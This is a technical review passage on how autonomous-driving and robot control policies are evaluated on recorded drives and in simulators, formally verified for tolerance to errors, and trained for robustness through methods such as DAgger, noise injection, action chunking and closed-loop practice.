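A score can detect inconsistent plans on recorded drives if it compares plans from consecutive frames. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) proposes such a measure, called Trajectory Prediction Consistency. NAVSIM's original comfort score evaluates each plan separately, and all eight models that Wang and colleagues compared scored at least 99.9% on it. NAVSIM's second version adds Extended Comfort, which checks whether consecutive plans require similar motion. On its leaderboard in March 2026, planners scored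 between 28% and 79% on this measure, even from the original positions. Consistent plans can still be bad, as when a model always plans to drive straight ahead.

### What recorded scoring is good for

Scoring a model on recorded drives is fast, safe and repeatable, and it uses real images. On NAVSIM, a model without random elements gets the same score every time, and three training runs of TransFuser differed by about half a point. Repeated runs of the same model on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, vary by about five points, so a small improvement can be hard to detect. Such a test also takes hours per model because each step depends on the one before, whereas a computer can score thousands of recorded scenes in parallel.

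Scores on recorded drives are useful for rejecting bad models early. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models in varied simulated traffic, and the model with the largest path error on recorded drives also drove worst in simulation. However, UniAD and VAD did not rank in the same order on the two tests. Recorded scores can also track progress within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which recorded error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular pattern as the company increased data and computing power, though this relationship did not hold between different designs.

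The easiest recordings are poor even for screening models. About 75% of scenes in nuScenes, a dataset that many developers have used to measure path error, involve simple straight driving. A small network given only the car's own motion, and no images, matched the best models on that dataset.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats scores on recorded drives as supporting evidence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

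### What simulators get wrong

Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator. In tests by Gao and colleagues, WA-JEPA completed 68% of turns on HUGSIM but 9% on AlpaSim, while Alpamayo 1.5 completed 42% on HUGSIM and 66% on AlpaSim. Five models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these models completed 64% of turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two. A high score on one simulator may mainly show that the model suits that simulator.

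Simulated images are one source of error. CARLA draws its streets with a game engine, so they don't look like camera images of real streets. Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings, but the reconstructions still contain flaws. When the driving model LTF was given artificial images of the same positions, its score for identifying roads, pavements and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, although its planning score barely changed.

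Simulated traffic can distort results even more. In nuPlan, a replay of the human drive scores 94 when other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements, but only 80 when they react, because the replayed car cannot respond to them. HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them at the car being tested. Replayed human drives score 0.88 in HUGSIM without the scripted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The overall score depends heavily on how a model reacts to unusual traffic and may not show whether it drives the road well.

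Simple vehicle models distort the effect of steering errors. NAVSIM and nuPlan both use a bicycle model without tyre slip, which exaggerates how far a steering error takes most cars off course at motorway speed and leaves out the loss of grip on ice or in tight bends.

Few studies check either kind of score against real vehicles. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on the road. Aich and colleagues tested theirs with small robot cars on an indoor course with traffic lights and moving toys, and on an uneven pedestrian plaza. Uncertainty-weighted error predicted the driving score best indoors, but ordinary average error predicted it better on the plaza.

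## Can tolerance to errors be proved before driving?

Tolerance to errors can be proved before driving for small networks and simple vehicles. A proof covers every case in a defined set, such as every strength of fog up to a maximum, whereas a test covers only the cases someone ran. But a proof is only as reliable as its mathematical description of the car, the camera and the road, and the calculations quickly become too large for realistic driving systems.

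### Pushing an interval through two neurons

Suppose a network with two neurons reacts to fog of strength s, where 0 is clear and 1 is the thickest fog considered. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, s)

h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5)

steering error = h₁ − 2·h₂, in degrees

Someone who drives only in clear weather and the thickest fog finds no error, because the formula gives zero error at both extremes, but at s = 0.5 the error is half a degree.

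Bound propagation covers all fog strengths at once by calculating with intervals instead of single numbers. Since s lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁. The input to the other neuron lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. For every fog strength in the range, the steering error is therefore at least 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and at most 1 − 2·0 = 1.

The limits are correct but too wide, since the true range is 0 to 0.5. An error of −1 would require h₁ to be 0, which happens only in clear weather, and h₂ to be 0.5, which happens only in the thickest fog. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both respond to the same fog. In a large network this happens at every layer. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives the rule for one layer, which multiplies the half-widths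 of the incoming intervals by the absolute values of the weights. Uncertainties therefore always add up, even where the real effects would cancel.

Dividing the fog range into pieces and bounding each piece separately gives tighter limits. The worst of these limits still holds for the whole range.

| Pieces | Computed range of the steering error |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1° to 1° |
| 2 | −0.5° to 1° |
| 4 | −0.25° to 0.75° |
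| 16 | −0.06° to 0.56° |

Four pieces are enough to show that this network is safe with the tolerance of 0.84 degrees from the lane-drift calculation, but one or two are not. The CROWN method also tightens the limits. It bounds each neuron with straight lines that depend on s, which preserves part of the connection between neurons. Here h₂ never exceeds 0.5·s, so the steering error is at least s − 2·0.5·s = 0, which is the exact lower limit.

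### Four steering networks on two simulated roads

Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to networks that steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator, on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road they trained one network on clear weather only and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 neurons, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888. The networks controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. On the arterial road, a conventional controller also took over the steering at the two junctions.

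To describe a disturbance mathematically, the team captured two images from exactly the same position, one in clear weather and one in, say, fog. They then blended them:

image(s) = clear image + s·(foggy image − clear image)

The strength s is a single number from 0 to 1, so bounding the steering over all its values involves one unknown instead of thousands of independent pixels. The team divided this range into 16 intervals at each position. With only four, one bound had been 1.07 times the tolerance.

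An earlier attempt used a physical formula for fog. Its images resembled the simulator's fog fairly closely, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's. Blending avoids this problem at full strength, because the image is then the simulator's own. At intermediate strengths the images may be unrealistic, since an equal blend of a daytime image and a night image with headlights on is not an image of dusk.

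### Why the average and not the worst image?

At each position, the calculation bounds how far the disturbance can move the network's steering from its clear-weather value. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well, because a brief steering error that then reverses hardly moves the car. So they averaged the deviation over the whole lap and compared the result with the 0.84-degree tolerance.

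The strength may differ at every position. The arterial had 133 positions, so testing only ten strengths at each would mean trying 10¹³³ combinations. The bound covers all of them and takes a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

But the average over a lap can be within tolerance even when a short stretch is dangerous. Suppose the steering were wrong by ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions, about 14 metres apart, and unaffected everywhere else. The lap average would be only 0.15 of the tolerance, but the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

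### The verdicts and the drives

The team drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The table compares the results with the calculated verdicts. It leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition. The lane budget is 0.67 metres.

| Road and training | Condition | Stayed in lane? | Furthest from centre | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | Yes | 0.40 m | Yes |
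| | Night | No | | No |
| | Low sun | No | | No |
| Highway, mixed | Fog | Yes | 0.11 m | Yes |
| | Night | Yes | 0.26 m | Yes |
| | Low sun | Yes | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | No | | No |
| | Night | No | | No |
| | Low sun | No | | No |
| Arterial, mixed | Fog | Yes | 0.59 m | No |
| | Night | Yes | 0.30 m | No |
| | Low sun | Yes | 0.67 m | Yes |

Ten of the twelve verdicts match the drives, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the team fitted the tolerance's 1.85-second constant on that road. On the arterial, four of the six verdicts match.

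The car came closest to leaving its lane in the certified arterial case, where it drifted as far as the lane allowed in low sun. The certificate covers only the extra deviation that low sun causes, and the tolerance is based on a car that starts in the centre of the lane. With this network, the car already strayed 0.40 metres from the centre in clear weather.

### Failures between the tested strengths

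In four of the six arterial cases, the worst setting was well away from full strength, and in two of them this changed whether the network could be certified. For the network trained only on clear weather, the average steering deviation at full strength was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have been certified in both cases if the bound had been calculated only at full strength. The deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and that calculating the bound revealed them.

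The drives only partly support this. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but those laps ran at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, so the criterion was wrong at the strength the team drove. The refusals turned out to be right, but they were based on other strengths, at which nobody has yet driven the car, and in fog the margin was only 1%. Averaging may have hidden a bad stretch of road. The car may also have drifted to positions from which the road looked different, and the bound does not cover those images.

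Both mismatches in the table concern the arterial network trained on all four conditions. It drove cleanly in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. When the fog or darkness had the same strength along the whole road, the network's average deviation stayed within the tolerance. But the team found patterns in which the strength changes from one position to the next and the deviation reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. A sound method therefore cannot certify a set that includes these patterns. They may not matter on a real road, where fog can be patchy but is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the way that always pushes the steering to the same side.

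The results apply only to a simulator at one low speed, and the steering tolerance is much smaller at motorway speed. The method also bounds the steering for a fixed series of images. When a car is driving, its steering determines the next image, and the proof does not cover this.

### Computing every state the car could enter

Reachability analysis deals with the closed loop directly. It starts from a set of states, for example every position within ten centimetres of the lane centre, and computes a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets reaches the edge of the lane, the car cannot leave its lane within the time covered.

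*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing the exact sets is intractable for a nonlinear system with a neural network in the loop. Programs therefore compute larger, simpler sets, often boxes with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state.

Each overestimate is the starting point for the next, so overestimates can compound just as action errors do. Suppose a car is x metres off course and its policy corrects a tenth of that at every step, so the next deviation is x − 0.1·x = 0.9·x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.9 and 0.9 after one step. But a program that analyses the policy separately finds only that x lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives −1.1 to 1.1. After 50 steps, the computed limit has grown to 117 metres, although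 the car is stable and its true deviation is at most about 0.005 metres.

Boxes have another weakness, called the wrapping effect. If the set of states turns by 45 degrees, the box around it must be 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns, a square is back where it started, but its box is 16 times as wide. With 360 smaller turns instead, the box ends up about 480 times as wide. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this effect often caused "rapidly compounding approximation errors" when the analysis of a network was chained to that of the machine it controls.

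When a computed set touches the edge of the lane, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach that part of the set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to analyse several steps together. In the example, keeping the correction as the expression −0.1·x, instead of replacing it with an interval, gives the exact answer, 0.9·x. Another remedy is to divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving each side of a box gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

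### What reachability programs can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs on 12 standard problems. The problem closest to everyday driving involves a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. All four programs proved, each in at most 3.2 seconds, that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake.

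A simulated drone whose state has 12 numbers was much harder. It must climb to a set height and be there after five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting positions and speeds was a hundred times narrower. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six programs on versions of these problems that advance in fixed time steps, and none solved the drone problem. Their own program, CLIPPER, solved ten of the twelve cases, more than any other. It analyses the network and the vehicle together over several steps and divides the problem further where the limits are too wide.

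Proofs can be hard even when the state is small. A spacecraft docking problem has a state of only four numbers and looks stable in simulations, but the set of possible states that CORA computes "explodes over time", and the problem remains unsolved. In another four-number problem, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds, and its controller updates every 0.02 seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove that the system settles, and it did so only after the starting ranges were cut to 40% of their size. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent updates add to the overestimate in the computed set.

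A proof also depends on the timing it assumes. Three programs proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, which treats the controller as acting continuously, found a starting state from which the pendulum misses its target range. A computation delay that the model leaves out could invalidate a proof in the same way.

### Regions that a system cannot leave

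Reachability analysis covers a limited time, whereas a Lyapunov function can cover a drive of any length. A Lyapunov function V, which is different from a Lyapunov exponent, assigns a number to every state. This number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If engineers have checked this for all states where V is below some level c, those states form a certified region. A run that starts in this region can never leave it, because V would have to rise.

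The invented brittle car shows how such a region yields an error tolerance. Its deviation x halves at every step when below 0.05 but grows by a tenth at every step beyond that. V = x² therefore falls at every step as long as the deviation is below 0.05, so that is the certified region. If an error e is added at every step, the next deviation is less than 0.5·0.05 + e, so the car stays in the region if e is at most 0.025. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the car tolerated errors of 0.02 but not 0.03.

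Because the conditions involve only one step, overestimates do not build up over time. But someone has to find a suitable V and check every state in the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained a neural controller together with its Lyapunov function, divided the region into cells, and used an optimisation program to prove for each cell that V falls. In one of their tests, a car follows a circle at 2 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance from the circle and its heading error, and its steering network has 177 parameters. Every training run produced a certified region, on average within about three minutes.

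The simplest Lyapunov function, a quadratic formula, had the largest certified region for this car, on average more than twice the area of the best neural one. The proof leaves out a small area around the target, where V changes too little to check numerically, so it shows that the car gets close to the circle and stays close, but not that it settles exactly on it.

### When the actuator changes

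A certified region applies to one closed loop, and an actuator error changes that loop. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) studied the effect of such errors in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers to turn or move an object to a target. Their Lyapunov function was the sum of squared distances from the target over the rest of the run, which falls at every step because the squared distance for the step just completed drops out. They trained a neural network to estimate this sum.

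The team then changed the actuators. Some delivered between 0.5 and 1.5 times the commanded movement, and others acted along axes rotated by 5 to 40 degrees. In 21 of 32 cases with rotated axes, including all 16 with a rotation of 30 degrees or more, the old region no longer met the Lyapunov conditions, so the certificate was invalid. The controller still reached the target from every starting state the team sampled.

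Tariq and colleagues could compute a new region for the changed actuator without retraining the controller. In 55 cases with actuator errors, the new region was always larger than those from two standard Lyapunov functions, though the team had chosen these cases because the standard functions did poorly on them. The team also simulated an underwater vehicle with 28 combinations of a controller and an actuator error, running each combination 200 times, and no run left the recomputed region.

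However, the method requires someone to identify the actuator error first, and computing a new region took 2.5 to 6.7 hours, so it can't respond to a fault that appears while driving. The regions are formally proved only for rotation in a plane. For the other tasks, the team searched for violations and found almost none, which is strong evidence but not proof. Nine of the 48 original controllers received no region because they did not hold the target stably enough.

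Other methods can include a known range of errors in the proof from the start. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for disturbances with a stated maximum size. As with the other methods, the computation its method needs grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

### How large a system can current tools handle?

The size limit depends mostly on whether the proof includes the feedback loop. The table combines the studies above with the problems in a yearly network verification competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

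| What the proof covers | Numbers that can vary | Size of network |
|---|---|---|
| One output of an image classifier, largest network attempted | Up to about 150,000 pixel values | 138 million parameters |
| Steering averaged over a series of images (Ghalan and colleagues) | One per image | Up to 101,888 neurons |
| A closed loop for a limited time (Sasaki and colleagues) | Up to 12 in the state | Under 1,000 neurons |
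| A Lyapunov function or similar certificate (Kaulen and colleagues) | 2 to 6 | 275 to about 4,000 parameters |

The first row shows what competitors attempted, and they may not have proved all of it. Neurons and parameters are also different units, and a network usually has many more parameters than neurons. Even so, controllers with closed-loop proofs are far smaller than the networks that steer from camera images.

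For a car that steers by camera, a closed-loop proof also needs a formula for how the image changes as the car moves. One of the competition problems, an aircraft moving along a taxiway, handles this with a second network that generates the camera image. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The controller and this second network together form a single network with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs. A proof for such a network covers the generated images, and it applies to the real aircraft only if the real camera images are among them.

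The way a controller is trained can make the proof much faster. Sasaki and colleagues report on two controllers, with the same number of neurons, for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained on individual states, while the proof for the one trained on whole sets of nearby states at once took 2.3 seconds.

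## Which training methods make a controller tolerate errors?

Controllers tolerate errors best when their training includes recovering from them. Engineers can record an expert while disturbing it, or let the controller make its own mistakes and show it how to recover. In one driving simulator, the second approach removed about 70% of the failures in which a car left the road or its route, but none of the collisions with vehicles ahead. Having the controller observe its surroundings less often or training it against artificial errors also helps, but under narrower conditions.

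### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) adds examples that an expert's recordings lack. Engineers first train a controller to imitate the expert from the recordings, then let it drive. Its mistakes take it to positions the expert never visited, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken at each one. The engineers add these examples to the existing data, retrain the controller and repeat.

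The main drawback is the time required of the expert, who has to judge the right steering angle for thousands of images from a car they are not steering. A half-trained policy is also dangerous on a real road. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that valid expert signals for driving are hard to obtain on a large scale. Recent driving studies therefore use a program as the expert and let the clone make its mistakes in simulation.

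An expert program that knows the exact position of every road user can mislead a clone trained to imitate it, because the expert may brake for a cyclist whom the clone's camera can't see. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) addresses this by matching the expert's field of view to the clone's. It also simulates the next moments to estimate whether the expert can still recover. These changes improved a driving model called SimLingo on several benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. But the estimate assumes that other road users don't react, so it can be wrong when they change course.

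### Disturbing the expert instead

In noise injection, engineers add random errors to the expert's actions while recording. When the car strays, the recording captures the expert's correction. The clone learns from the action the expert intended, not the disturbed action the car carried out. Engineers collect the data only once and never let a half-trained policy drive.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential growth of the clone's errors. If half of the recordings contain noise of size σ and the other half none, then

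error in use ≤ C·H·(training error)/σ²

where H is the number of steps and both errors are sums of squares over a run. C depends on the system but not on H or the amount of data. The result holds even if the machine is unstable without a controller, provided that the expert stabilises it. The machine, the expert and the clone must all respond smoothly, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smoothly they respond. Within that limit, more noise gives a better guarantee.

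Plain random noise is enough because it enters through the actions, as the clone's own errors will later. It also pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors last longest, which gives the clone the widest range of examples where they are most useful. In the one-line model, random errors of typical size σ produce deviations of about 1.2σ when a is 0.5 and 2.3σ when a is 0.9.

Recordings without noise also matter, because when noise acts in many directions at once, the expert almost never passes exactly through its normal state. A clone trained only on noisy recordings can be wrong in that state, where it will later spend most of its time.

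Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on two simulated runners, a flat two-legged "cheetah" (HalfCheetah) and a humanoid. They compared it with DAgger and with DART, which shapes the noise to resemble the clone's errors. Both received the same number of expert runs, spread over five rounds. On HalfCheetah, large enough noise raised the clone's reward substantially, to the level of DAgger and DART. On the humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either method, which the team attributes to poor runs by half-trained policies and overly aggressive noise shaping.

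The largest noise on HalfCheetah changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The clone improved when its training targets were the intended actions, but the result was catastrophic when they were the disturbed actions. Too much noise can also make the humanoid expert fall over, so the team capped the noise at the level where about a fifth of the recording time was lost to falls.

### Carrying out several actions before looking again

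With action chunking, a policy predicts a series of actions from one observation, and the machine carries out several of them before the policy receives another observation. Observing less often can reduce errors in a stable system, where deviations fade without correction, because a policy trained by imitation may respond to them wrongly.

Suppose a deviation shrinks by a tenth per step if left alone, but the clone's mistaken reaction triples it each time the clone observes the state. If the clone observes at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3·0.9 = 2.7 per step. If it observes only every 11 steps, the factor between observations is 3·0.9¹¹ = 0.94, so the deviation shrinks. Even if the reaction made the deviation ten times as large, observing every 22 steps would be enough to shrink it.

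Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so 22 steps suffice in the example. The proof also requires that the policy would stabilise some imagined version of the system, which need not resemble the real one.

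In experiments, an ordinary network trained to predict chunks of actions benefited from chunking without any such requirement. The experiments used a variant of the constructed system that is itself stable but in which clones drift exponentially. All the clones matched the expert's recordings almost perfectly, yet those that took observations often still drifted away. Chunking reduced the drift.

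The benefit comes from carrying out the chunk rather than just predicting it. A policy that predicts 16 actions but carries out only the first before predicting again still reacts at every step, so the guarantee does not apply. In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, success depended more on the number of actions carried out than on the number predicted.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy commands positions, and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each one. Two arms that start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands end up close together. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. If deviations grow by 10% per step, they become 2.6 times as large over a ten-step chunk, before the policy can respond.

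A car does not return to its lane by itself, so the guarantee does not cover chunks of steering angles. It may apply more closely if the network plans a path and a separate controller keeps the car on it. That controller would have to accurately measure the car's position relative to the path, and the rest of the loop would have to be stable too.

Even in a stable system, a long chunk delays the response to anything new. In the tool task, success rose with chunk length and then fell. The longest chunks had 32 actions at 20 per second, or 1.6 seconds without feedback. If a child stepped into the road just after an observation, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 32 metres before it began to respond. Long chunks also work poorly with noise injection, because the expert's later actions respond to random pushes that come after the first observation, so the clone has to learn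 from targets it can't predict.

The alternative is to train a driving model so that frequent planning becomes safe. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained models in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. At high planning rates, their collision rates were up to 27.0% lower on the nuScenes dataset and up to 79.5% lower in denser traffic than those of models trained only on recordings.

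### Letting a driving model practise in simulation

Closed-loop training exposes a model to the results of its own actions. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey by NVIDIA researchers and others, divides the design into three choices. The actions can come from the model itself or from disturbed recordings of an expert. The response to those actions can come from the real world, a simulator or a learned model that generates video. Training can reward good driving, imitate an expert, or do both. For models that drive from camera images, the simulator has to produce new images at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

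*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) reduces this expense by using two simulators. A teacher first learns to drive by trial and error in a fast simulator containing only a map and boxes that represent road users. The student then drives from images in the AlpaSim simulator. At each position the student reaches, the program copies the scene into the fast simulator, lets the teacher drive on from there, and trains the student to plan the same path.

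The team tried this on a version of TransFuser and on VaVAM, and evaluated both on 441 scenes held out from training. They compared it with further behaviour cloning and with RoaD, in which the policy drives but the training guides it back towards the recorded human path. They measured the path errors over the next three seconds, using simulated images.

| Further training | TransFuser path error | TransFuser driving score | VaVAM path error | VaVAM driving score |
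|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 m | 26.5 | 6.78 m | 3.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.60 m | 12.8 | 4.43 m | 25.2 |
| RoaD | 0.75 m | 32.9 | 4.92 m | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 1.67 m | 41.8 | 6.20 m | 37.1 |

Behaviour cloning cut TransFuser's path error to one-seventh but also halved its driving score. For VaVAM, however, cloning alone achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement that OPTED did, so only part of OPTED's gain came from closed-loop practice.

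OPTED also increased the share of scenes in which TransFuser caused a collision, from 10.2% to 23.4%. The distance between infractions of all kinds rose from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres, so the car may have met more traffic because it stayed on the road for longer. VaVAM's collision rate fell from 18.6% to 13.5%. In a separate comparison of policies that used no images, OPTED matched direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth as many simulated interactions.

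In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied closed-loop training to a recent version of comma.ai's openpilot and tested it on 433 AlpaSim scenes. A scene counts as failed if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. The table omits side collisions and unclassified failures.

| Version of the model | Failed scenes | Left the road or route | Hit something in front |
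|---|---|---|---|
| As released by comma.ai | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human drives | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After closed-loop training | 35 | 16 | 15 |

The first improvement is little evidence of tolerance to errors. The released model had no route input and could not turn at junctions, and training on human drives added that ability. The second improvement came mainly from training on the model's own mistakes. Over five rounds, the team let the model drive and computed a smooth path back to the lane from the positions it reached, which served as the training target. The path had to return the car to the lane within two to three seconds without excessive sideways acceleration. The program set no target if the car was more than five metres or 60 degrees off.

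Omitting these corrections from the final training lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.79, close to the 0.77 of the model trained only on human drives. The team also trained on recorded images shifted by up to a metre or rotated by a few degrees, with the human path as the target. Leaving those out lowered the score by 0.06 in a separate test that kept all the closed-loop data. Training on disturbed recordings therefore complemented training on the model's own mistakes. Gao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the disturbed images cover the area around every recorded position, whereas the model's own drives cover only the places it happened to reach.

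Front collisions did not fall, because none of the corrections taught the car to slow down. The program that converts the model's plan into motion uses a rule to control following distance, and disabling this rule raised front collisions from 15 to 76.

Collecting the data and training took only about 36 hours on one graphics processor, and the team trained only 5% of the model's parameters. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The team chose the training recipe using the same 433 scenes as the final test, so the final score probably overstates its performance somewhat.

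### Training against the worst error

In action-robust reinforcement learning, a controller trains in a simulator while an adversary alters its actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) studied two versions. In one, the adversary sometimes replaces the controller's action with its own, and in the other it adds a disturbance to the controller's action. The controller learns to earn as much reward as it can against the most harmful adversary. Because training includes the consequences of each disturbance, the controller can also learn to recover from them.

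RobustVLA, a method by Guo and colleagues, trains robot models on fixed recordings, so it has to work without a simulator. It takes the worst-case errors from the search described earlier, limited to 0.03, and trains the model on both the original and the disturbed actions. This discourages the model from relying too heavily on one exact action and gives extra weight to examples it fits badly. But the recordings contain no images of where the disturbed actions would have led, so the model gets no practice at recovery.

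The full method also trains on disturbed images and instructions, and it more often selects the kinds that currently do the most harm. Across 17 disturbances, its success rate with the model π0 was 12.6 percentage points higher than that of BYOVLA, a program that edits distracting parts of the image. With OpenVLA, it was 10.4 points higher. Compared with the same models without any robustness training, the gains were 14.0 points for π0 and 13.2 for OpenVLA. The table breaks down the π0 results by part of the training.

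| Training of π0 | No disturbance | Disturbed actions | Disturbed images | All 17 disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| With worst-case action errors | 96.0% | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| With disturbed inputs | 94.9% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 71.7% |
| With both | 95.5% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 76.6% |

Training on worst-case action errors alone therefore raised success by only 2.2 points overall, but by 8.3 points when the researchers disturbed the actions. Most of that gain came in runs with constant errors of 0.03, where success rose from 23.0% to 44.9%. With Gaussian noise, it rose only from 31.4% to 36.3%. Even the full method failed in almost half of the runs with disturbed actions.

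The gains were larger on a real robot arm with only 25 demonstrations per task. The tests included wrongly calibrated motors and interference with the command signal, along with disturbed images, instructions and surroundings. RobustVLA's average success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. More demonstrations also help. On one task, ordinary π0's success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%.

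### Keeping similar runs together

Training can also aim to reduce the rate at which nearly identical runs separate, which the Lyapunov exponent measures. Young and Pugeault did this in their 2024 study of chaotic walkers. Dreamer V3, one of the learning methods they tested, builds a model that predicts the future with some randomness. They had the model predict three futures from the same state and penalised the controller for differences between them.

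The penalty lowered the exponent in six of seven tasks, but only one system became stable. For the standing walker, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, so a small deviation took about 11 steps to double instead of 4. For the walking walker, it fell only from 0.161 to 0.141. The reward rose from 646 to 698 for the running walker but fell from 738 to 675 for the running cheetah.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) addresses a likely cause of the chaos. The usual reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so it does not reward the controller for keeping the rest of the body on a particular course. GIFT runs a trained controller from 128 starting positions and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward that does not depend on the original task. At each step, the program finds the point on the reference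 run closest to the current observation and rewards the controller for moving towards the next point. The new reward covers every observed quantity, including the position of each leg.

They applied GIFT to controllers trained with two reinforcement learning methods, SAC and PPO. The table gives the largest exponent per step.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
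| Walker, standing | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Walker, walking | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Walker, running | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.064 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.206 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

Young and Pugeault describe the reduction as roughly tenfold for both methods, but their figures support this only for SAC, where it ranges from about 8-fold to more than 50-fold. With PPO, the exponent fell at most about threefold, and it rose on the walker's walking task. PPO's low exponents on the humanoid also mean little, because those controllers had never learned the tasks and earned fewer than 100 points out of 1,000 even before GIFT.

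After GIFT, the exponents remain positive, so small deviations still grow, but much more slowly. With SAC, a deviation of 0.0001 in the walking humanoid would have reached 1 within 50 steps before GIFT, but would grow to only about 0.003 over 1,000 steps afterward. SAC's rewards stayed about the same or rose, partly because the humanoid fell less often. With PPO, the walker's reward for walking fell from 961 to 904.

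GIFT trains the controller to follow one successful run, which may be a poor guide when conditions change. Young and Pugeault warn that the controller may not return to this reference run if it starts in conditions far from those in which they recorded the run. A car could not follow one recorded drive through changing traffic, so the method suits repetitive movements better than driving.

### The price in normal conditions

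In most of these experiments, robustness training reduced normal performance little or not at all. RobustVLA lowered π0's success rate without disturbances by half a point. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three robot models on disturbed images and instructions, and the models' success rates without disturbances changed by −1.0, −0.75 and +2.75 points.

Some conflict is still likely, because a controller needs to respond to small details in a clear image but ignore similar changes when they are noise. Xie and colleagues therefore train first on increasingly severe disturbances, then on undisturbed data. On OpenVLA, this worked better than mixing disturbed and undisturbed data throughout. When they left out the final stage, success with familiar image disturbances fell to 45.0%, below the original model's 47.0%.

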